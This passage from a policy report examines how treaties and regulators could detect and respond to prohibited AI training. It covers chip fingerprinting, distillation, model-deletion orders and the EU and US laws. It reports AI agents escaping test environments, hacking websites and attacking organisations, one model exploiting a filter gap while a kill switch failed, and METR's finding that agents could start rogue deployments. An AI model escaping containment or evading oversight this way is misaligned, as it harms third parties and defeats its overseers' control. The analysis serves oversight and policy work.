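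Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's outputs. He said Moonshot used an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He accepted that some distillation is legitimate but objected to doing it covertly. Unlike the chip purchases, this breaks the American companies' terms of service and leaves evidence in their own customer records. A company can look for that evidence while its model is still being copied, and can close the accounts without waiting for a government.

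*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut Moonshot out and that the company has turned to models from Google and Meta instead. Early detection seems to have moved the problem to other suppliers. Distillation would also be awkward for a treaty with a compute threshold, because a developer that copies from a stronger model benefits from the computation that went into that model, but its own training run could stay under the limit.

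Governments had very little time to act on the accusation. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, according to the Chinese cost estimate discussed earlier, although ChinaTechNews wrote on 23 July that anyone could already download the model. If the later date is right, the White House made its accusation public five days before Moonshot released the weights. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that week that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". No government could have organised either in five days, and the threat of them probably could not have kept the weights offline.

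### What the weights revealed

Public technical evidence came on 12 November, sixteen weeks after the accusation, when Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Its author, Will DePue, is a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, a non-profit, according to a TechCrunch description cited in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026).

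DePue's method relies on the random numbers that software fills a model with before training. The software calculates these numbers from a starting number called a seed. The chip does this in many parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores it has. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement of numbers on a B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, than on a GB200 or GB300, which have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original arrangement. DePue searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best reproduced those traces.

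Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper. With so many combinations, some will match by luck, and the best of these should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of distance from ordinary random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

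I think the identification of the chips is close to settled for those two models. The only alternative Unemployment Labs found is specially configured AMD hardware, which is also restricted from export to China. The report rules this out for V4-Flash and describes it as very unlikely for the other five.

### What the fingerprint leaves open

The fingerprint shows which kind of chip produced the starting numbers. This is evidence that the same kind of chip did the training, but a developer could create the starting numbers on one machine and train on others. Unemployment Labs acknowledges this and adds that its findings do not establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls.

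The fingerprint also does not measure the size of a training run, so an inspector could not use it to tell whether a run had crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. The report instead uses the usual formula for training compute to estimate that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and MiniMax-M3 only 500 to 600. If K3 was trained on other hardware, the estimate provides no information about Moonshot's Blackwell chips. Even on the report's assumptions, K3 could have needed anywhere from 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

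The location of the chips matters most for the legal question. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls it an open secret in the industry that Blackwell chips reach China "physically or virtually". *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) argues that a great many restricted chips arrived physically. China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports shipping there, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them. Some of that gap is ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But the servers that pass through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI hardware.

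They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, 150 times the power of the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s. A prosecutor would have strong evidence that somebody smuggled chips and that Moonshot used Blackwell chips, but nothing tying a particular chip to a particular model.

### How long detection took

The table shows the delay for each of the six models up to DePue's report. The last column adds the training time assumed in the report. Its figures are minimums, because developers rarely release a model on the day its training ends.

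| Model | Released in 2026 | Months from release to report | Months from start of training to report, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April | 6½–7½ | 8–9½ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 6½–7½ | 8½–10½ |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | 4½–5½ | 6½–8½ |
| Kimi K3 | July | 4 | 6–7 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October | ½–1½ | 2½–4½ |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November | Under ½ | Unclear, as it may be K3 with further training |

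The long delays at the top of the table are a little misleading. The traces were in DeepSeek's published files from April, but nobody invented a way to read them until November. Finding traces in the next model may take only days, as it did with K3.1-Pro.

Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, suggests that the method could have given some warning. Most of its weights are older ones from Hopper chips, but Unemployment Labs found a small part that matches the B200 or B300. If the test had existed in early June, outsiders could have learned before K3's launch that Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips, though they would not have learned about the training run.

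A faster test helps only until developers adapt to it. A developer that wanted to hide its hardware could, with almost no extra effort, generate the starting numbers on a permitted chip or an ordinary processor and move them to the Blackwell cluster before training. DePue's six models are good evidence partly because their developers had no reason to expect the test.

The American government may have been confident much earlier. Officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell chips, and Kratsios was sure enough about K3 to say so within days of its launch. But other governments could not check his claim, a problem the United States had also faced with Russia's 9M729 missile. Evidence in model weights is easier to check, because anyone can download K3 and repeat the search, including a Chinese laboratory that expects DePue to be wrong.

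### What followed by December

On 15 November, three days after DePue's report, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new rule on remote access. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. DePue's report is very unlikely to have caused the rule. Wiley Rein calls it "long-awaited", and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had left his post as head of Nvidia and has since returned.

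The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. "Large" means more than about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, by the conversion in Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five countries, including Thailand, where sending advanced chips to any customer now generally requires a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

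That limit is low enough to slow a large training run considerably. If K3 took 2,000 Blackwell chips three months, or 3,000 chips two months, then 330 chips would need about a year and a half to do the same work. Linked data centres count as one, so a developer could not avoid the limit by spreading the run over several connected sites. But the limit covers only part of the problem. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

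Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The deadline, 17 February 2027, is 210 days after Kratsios's accusation, whereas the calculation for the imaginary run allowed 60 days for a response. In 210 days, a developer with the cluster that DePue estimates for K3 could complete two more runs of the same size.

On 24 November, the Commerce Department also added seven companies to the Entity List, none of them a developer in DePue's report. Six are affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The seventh is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that officials opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales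 records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, 17 months before the listing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled the case.

Alibaba disputes the listing. It told the Chinese business magazine Caixin that Apex had never transferred any controlled chips and that it would defend its rights in court (*美国将Megaspeed等东南亚公司加入出口管制黑名单 其中一家与阿里关联*, 2026). DePue's results don't support either side, since the newest Alibaba models he could read all match Hopper. Singapore is separately investigating Megaspeed. It had earlier investigated the company's former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution, because the chips had only passed through the country.

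Private companies have reacted faster and more harshly than governments. Nanos and colleagues write that by early December, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, including servers customers had already ordered. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. The risk of violating the new rule was enough to make these firms act without proof against any particular developer.

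### What the response could still recover

None of these measures limits the use of a model. ChinaTechNews observed in July that targeted sanctions against Moonshot would not ban K3, because people could still download it. The November rule removed the only American export category for model weights, which came from a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration never enforced.

American sanctions could still have threatened some of Moonshot's other gains. In July, the company was trying to close a funding round at a valuation of up to $50 billion and was considering a listing in Hong Kong, and sanctions could have kept some investors away. Delaying its next model would be a larger penalty. Nvidia chips outside China had reportedly been decisive for Kimi K3. According to Cornelißen, insiders quoted in the press say that the time between releases of Moonshot's leading models could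 grow from six months to twelve or more if the company loses all access to computing abroad. Kimi K4 would then appear in the middle of 2027.

As with CFC-11, enforcement can limit only what comes next. A six-month delay is a real setback for one developer, and in a field that moves this fast it may matter more than a fine. But it is hard to judge how much of the delay is due to the chip rule, because American companies were cutting off distillation at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two measures as a joint squeeze. The forecasts also come from people inside companies that would like the rule relaxed.

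Whether the July accusation deterred anyone is even less certain. Ant Group released a Blackwell-matched model in October and Moonshot released another in November, but neither release clearly shows defiance. Ant Group may have started its training run before Kratsios spoke, and Moonshot's K3.1-Pro may be K3 with some further training. At the time, the developers also faced only a small chance of a small penalty, because Washington had just decided against listing DeepSeek and the two obvious routes to the chips were arguably legal.

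### How far the case resembles a treaty violation

China never agreed to the American export rule and has no duty to help enforce it. Under a treaty, the United States could have asked to inspect Moonshot's data centres or see the records of K3's training, and a refusal would have been evidence. The treaty would also have to specify in advance whose training run it is when a Chinese company rents chips in Thailand. The export rule did not settle this, and Morrison Foerster thinks the government's current account of which past rentals were legal is open to challenge. A violator accused under vague terms can spend months arguing about definitions, as the Soviet Union did over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

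The rule also restricts the wrong thing for this purpose. Moonshot would not have broken it by training K3 on Chinese chips, however large the run. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, a model that the Chinese company Meituan says it trained entirely on another kind of specialised AI chip. A treaty on training would have to cover that run too. The fingerprint could still help inspectors catch a false declaration, for example if a developer declared that it had trained a model on a registered Hopper cluster but the weights matched Blackwell. The test is less useful within the Hopper generation because it cannot distinguish the H800, a version for the Chinese market, from the more tightly controlled H100.

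The most important difference is that these developers published their weights. Without them, DePue would have had nothing to examine, and the claim about K3 might have remained an accusation on X. A developer that keeps a banned model for internal use or sells access to it online leaves no such evidence, unless a treaty lets inspectors see the weights. The delays in the table are therefore close to the best case for this kind of evidence.

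Penalties based on published weights could also make detection harder over time. Moonshot gained users and prestige by releasing K3 openly, but the release also revealed which chips it used. If such releases lead to penalties, the next developer with restricted hardware has a reason to keep its weights private. Other states would then know less about the model, although they would have a better chance of getting it deleted because fewer copies would exist.

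## Domestic enforcement against AI models that already exist

The United States had little power over Moonshot, a foreign company that had already published its weights. Regulators have much more power over a company within their own courts' jurisdiction, because they can demand its documents and question its staff. American regulators have used such powers since 2019 to make companies delete trained models. Those cases were about unlawfully obtained data rather than the size of a training run, but they are the best evidence of what a government can do once a model exists.

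### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company has built a model on data it had no right to use, the FTC can seek an order to destroy both the model and the data, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* traces this remedy to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

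**Everalbum (2021).** The Californian company Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC, the company later told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but it was on by default for most of them and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, and sold some of that technology to business customers. It had promised to delete users' photos when they closed their accounts, but it kept them.

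The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data. The words "in part" prevent a company from saving a model by showing that most of its training data was lawful. Everalbum paid nothing. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* notes that the company would owe a civil penalty only if it later broke the order, and the maximum at the time was $43,280 per violation.

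The FTC checked compliance mainly through documents. The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, and send a full compliance report after a year. The FTC could also demand records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers, and it kept its ordinary power to compel evidence. The order did not provide for inspectors to search the company's computers.

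A copy could therefore have survived on a forgotten server or an employee's laptop. The order also allowed Everalbum to keep a model if another law or a court required it, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, as long as the company declared this and deleted the model afterwards. The know-how was even harder to remove. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether such an order destroys the intellectual property in a model or only one implementation of it. If it destroys only the implementation, the same engineers can train a replacement on lawful data. Everalbum closed the Ever app in August 2020, before the settlement, but its face recognition business was still operating as Paravision in May 2021, according to a client note by the law firm Weil (2021).

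**WW and Kurbo (2022).** WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies collected children's personal data without their parents' permission. Hundreds of users signed up as over 13, later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies.

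A federal court approved the settlement in March 2022. The companies paid $1.5 million and had 90 days to destroy any models they had developed with the data. They again had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes another clause that barred the companies from "using, or benefitting from" the children's data without parental consent. A copy of a model could have survived here too, but using it would probably have been another violation.

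**Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers as a result. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, making it the closest of these cases to a deployment ban. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct other companies to do the same. Two contractors had helped build its database, so full deletion depended partly on their cooperation. Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year, but there was reason to doubt such assurances because the FTC said Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data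 security.

These orders came years after the conduct they punished, and a more recent case took even longer. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai 3 million user photos to train face recognition models. The FTC opened an investigation after a newspaper article in 2019 and settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai then certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models. The FTC had no authority to penalize OkCupid for the alleged violations, and it did not accuse Clarifai of anything.

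| Company | When the conduct took place | Settlement | Evidence of deletion | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2017–2019 | 2021 | Sworn statement | None |
| WW and Kurbo | From 2014 | 2022 | Sworn statement | $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid | 2012–2020 | 2023 | Yearly certification by the chief executive | None |
| OkCupid and Clarifai | 2014 | 2026 | Certificate for the photos, statement to a member of Congress for the models | None |

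Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, and both figures are needed to work out the recoverable share. A face recognition model from 2014 was surely obsolete by 2026, so Clarifai probably lost very little by deleting it. Everalbum may have lost more, because its models were newer when it was ordered to delete them. Both companies kept whatever they had earned from the models before deletion.

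### The EU's rules for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any of this to the agreements researchers have proposed, because it uses a compute threshold. It applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers put on the European market. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the whole market. The developer may train such a model but must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights against theft and report serious incidents.

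This disclosure duty can alert the Commission early in a long training run. The hypothetical developer with 10,000 H100s would cross 10²⁵ FLOP on day 23, so the Commission should hear by day 37 at the latest, with more than six months of training left. In practice the notice should come earlier, since a developer booking that many chips for eight months would know roughly how much computation they will perform. The weakness is that the developer has to report itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

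The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market or recall it. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

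So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients, but dates the requests to 1 September. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

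The EU put its hardest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since.

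By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The power to recall a model is in force, but there is no sign that the Commission has used it or fined anyone under these rules.

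This is slow, considering that detection was easy because the companies disclosed the incidents themselves. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal case, while the calculation for the imaginary run allowed other governments 60 days for the whole response. But the Commission's powers were new, and a regulator's first case usually takes longer than later ones.

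### The research exemption

The AI Act's exemption for research matters more for prohibited training than the delay does. Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers them, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Nobody has tested either reading in court.

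If the lawyers are right, a developer could train a very large model and use it for its own research with few or no obligations to the Commission until it brought the model to market. The powers to withdraw and recall are similarly limited because they are designed for products, and a model that never leaves the company has no customers to recall it from. Yet a secret training run would probably bring its first benefits through internal use.

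A recall works best when customers use a model through the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off within minutes. It works less well for open-weight models. The Commission could order a developer like Moonshot to stop offering K3 in Europe, and European websites would probably remove the files, but the order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

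California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. The imaginary run stops at exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, so SB 53 would apply only once the developer trained the model a little further.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Unlike the disputed parts of the EU law, SB 53 plainly covers models used inside the company, because it requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries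 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

A developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. No such penalty seems to have become public. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Holding companies to documents they wrote themselves is awkward because a company can always say what it had meant, and a compute threshold would leave less room for such disputes.

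New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the version passed by the legislature in June 2025 allowed.

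Neither state's law provides for deleting a model that breaks its rules. The laws produce information and small fines. The information could still be valuable to an international inspectorate, because California could sue over a false report to the state, whereas a false statement in a company blog post often has no legal consequence.

### Fines and revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. The table shows how long the company would need, at that rate, to bring in revenue equal to the maximum fine under each rule.

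| Rule | Maximum fine | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion at this rate | 11 days |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| Breach of an FTC order, at the 2021 rate | $43,280 per violation | 20 seconds |

Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter, so the fines would burden it a little more than the last column implies. They would also weigh more on smaller companies. A developer with annual revenue just above California's $500 million line would need about 18 hours to take in $1 million. Still, a penalty of this size seems very unlikely to change a decision about a training run whose chips cost $300 million.

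The EU's maximum fine is much larger than SB 53's. For Anthropic, it would just reach the $2 billion needed in the earlier example of a violation worth $1 billion, while fines under SB 53 would reach that amount only after 2,000 separate violations. For Google's parent, Alphabet, whose 2025 revenue was about $400 billion, the EU maximum would be around $12 billion.

The EU calculates its maximum fine from turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. At that rate, three per cent of annual revenue is $168 million, a twelfth of the figure in the table. A fine imposed in 2026 would therefore have been small relative to what the company now earns. A fine in 2027 could be far larger, so delay would raise the maximum here, although it usually weakens a penalty. A developer whose revenue was still low when the Commission decided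 its case could receive only a small fine, even if the banned model later made it rich.

Fines are also only part of the cost. A company accused of breaking a safety law may lose customers or its share price may fall, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose such risks to investors. These losses could easily exceed a million dollars, but legislators can't set their size in advance because it depends on how investors and customers react.

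### The White House pact and the bills in Congress

The Joint Commitment that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has none of these enforcement mechanisms. According to The News International, it calls for "robust internal controls" against hacking and work with outside auditors, without further detail. It names no regulator or penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding". Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the idea of independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

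The pact may be enforceable indirectly. Everalbum got into trouble for breaking promises to its users, and a company that advertised its commitment to the pact while ignoring it might similarly be deceiving customers. Such a case would be difficult to bring because the pact's promises are so vague that a company could claim to have kept almost any of them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that existing law would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage has happened.

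Congress is considering stricter proposals, but none had become law by early December. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A single violation lasting a year would cost up to $91 million, or about half a day of Anthropic's revenue.

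Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

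Approval before release is a control that applies before the public can use a model, but the developer asks for it when the model is finished or nearly so. If the government refuses, the model still exists on the developer's servers, where employees may be able to use it and a thief could steal it. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to make detection earlier, because evaluators who work inside the company could learn of a training run while it was under way. This depends on the evaluators having access to training and not just to finished models.

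### What a treaty body could borrow

A domestic deletion order relies on threats that a treaty body usually cannot make. If an executive swears falsely that a model is gone, a prosecutor can seek a prison sentence. If the FTC doubts the statement, it can demand the company's records and compel employees to testify. An international inspectorate has only the access that its members have granted, and a government will probably protect an official who signs a false declaration on its behalf. A defence ministry's sworn statement that it had deleted a model would therefore be much weaker evidence than a company's.

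Domestic enforcement also began with cases that were relatively easy to prove. Everalbum's users could see that face recognition was on, and Rite Aid's customers knew when a guard had stopped them. Outsiders would have no such direct experience of a secret training run. Agencies with subpoena power still needed years to settle the easier cases, so a treaty body should not plan on getting a model deleted within months unless the violator cooperates.

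Regulators can more easily use market access as leverage across borders. The Commission is putting pressure on two American companies over events in their testing environments, and it can do so without an American court because both want to sell in Europe. A group of treaty members could threaten a foreign developer in the same way, even if the developer's own government refused to act. The threat would be much weaker against a military laboratory, which has no European customers to lose.

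The wording of the FTC's orders is also worth copying. The FTC made Everalbum delete models it had developed even partly with the tainted data, and a treaty could likewise require developers to delete models trained on a banned model's outputs. That rule would cover distillation, where it is fairly clear which models must be deleted. It is harder to say what should happen to a later model if the banned one only wrote some of the code used to train it. Deleting everything a banned model had helped with might mean deleting most of a company's recent work, and no government is likely to agree to that in advance.

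Inspectors would also lose evidence if every copy of a banned model were deleted at once, because the weights help show how the developer trained it. A clause in the Everalbum order dealt with this problem by allowing the company to keep a model for a court case and requiring a second sworn statement when the case was over. States that distrust each other would have to agree on who keeps the last copy before deleting the others.

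## Design studies: which treaty obligations still work once a model exists

An international inspectorate cannot send an executive to prison for lying about a deleted model, so it depends on what members have promised and what they would lose by breaking the promise. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the creation of any model that could cause a catastrophe just by running because, they write, once one exists, governments have to control inference as well as training. They add that checking that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is doing. Their draft treaty therefore concentrates on training, but it also contains response clauses that would apply after a late discovery.

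### Deployment bans

A deployment ban is easiest to check when the violator wants customers. A developer that releases a model publicly has to tell people it exists, and any foreign government can then open an account or download the files. After discovery, the ban would require the developer to close the service and take the files down. Inspectors can confirm within minutes that the service is offline, and the developer loses its future revenue from the service. If the developer has published the weights, however, other people can keep using them.

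A developer could also sell the model widely without announcing it, for instance by putting it into an existing product under an older model's name. Inspectors could buy access like any other customer and, if the treaty gave them a copy of the declared model, compare its answers with the product's. Commercial use also leaves contracts and invoices, and customers may notice that the product has suddenly improved. Proving which model produced the answers would be the hardest part, because developers update their products often.

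If only the developer's own staff use the model, there are no customers to ask, and the chips that trained it can also run many copies of it. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, where N is again the number of weights the model uses for each token. If the imaginary model were as large as Kimi K3 and the 10,000 H100s worked at a tenth of full speed, they could run about 96,000 copies at once, each writing 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person can read. From outside, the data centre would look much as it did during training.

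Harm can also begin inside the developer. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal research models escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model had found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer may look up, and that the kill switch failed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

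In an October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI points out that a model still in development may not have finished its safety training. The company also had its strongest models attack its defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software) and found new routes to the internet.

A treaty that banned only public release would not have covered the September escape, because the model had no outside users. Even a ban on all use might not have covered it if negotiators had treated testing as part of training. To cover such an escape, they would have to count every run of an unfinished model as deployment or add a separate duty to contain models during training.

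A developer can also benefit from a model before releasing it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

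If a banned model doubles the pace of its developer's research while rivals that obey the treaty continue at the old pace, each month of detection delay adds a month to the developer's lead. Deleting the model stops the lead from growing but does not shrink it. If the model speeds up research by a factor of only 1.1, a month of delay adds about three days. A real violation would probably have a smaller effect than METR's central estimate suggests, because rivals could use permitted models, and only the banned model's extra ability over those would count.

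METR also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A ban on public release would not reduce this danger and might increase it by encouraging developers to keep their strongest models internal.

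Checking a ban on internal use would require inspectors to see what the model is doing. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already monitor inference, for example to catch users who want help with biological weapons, but nobody knows how complete that monitoring is. A treaty body would need to detect less distinctive activity, such as ordinary programming that improves the next model. Baker and colleagues limit their study of verification to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A research team that used a banned model on a few hundred chips would fall below that scale.

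When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, running existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They gave this as a reason monitoring would be easier at first. METR's finding a year later weakens that assumption, at least for a company that can give its models as much computing power as Anthropic can.

### Disclosure duties

A disclosure duty reduces what inspectors have to prove. Suppose the developer in the running example has to account for all the work on its 10,000 H100s. It declares a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit. At half the chips' peak speed, that run would take about 208,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). The real run takes 2.3 million chip-days, so the developer has to invent a use for the other 2.1 million, such as work for customers. That account has to agree with the invoices,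 the network traffic and what its staff remember.

The duty lets inspectors prove a violation by showing that any part of the declaration is false, even if they never learn what the model can do or how large the run was. For example, they could find that one of the customers doesn't exist. Without the duty, they have to establish that the run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues separate checking declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones, in known or hidden data centres. A developer that never declares its cluster is harder to catch, because it has made no statement for inspectors to disprove. But finding the cluster is enough to prove a violation, whatever the chips were computing.

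A treaty could apply the same principle to finished models. Developers would register a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that anyone with the file can recalculate and that changes if any number in the file changes. Inspectors who found a large model missing from the register could then show a breach without estimating its training compute. A violator could get around this by registering the banned model as a permitted one with a false history. Inspectors would then need its training records.

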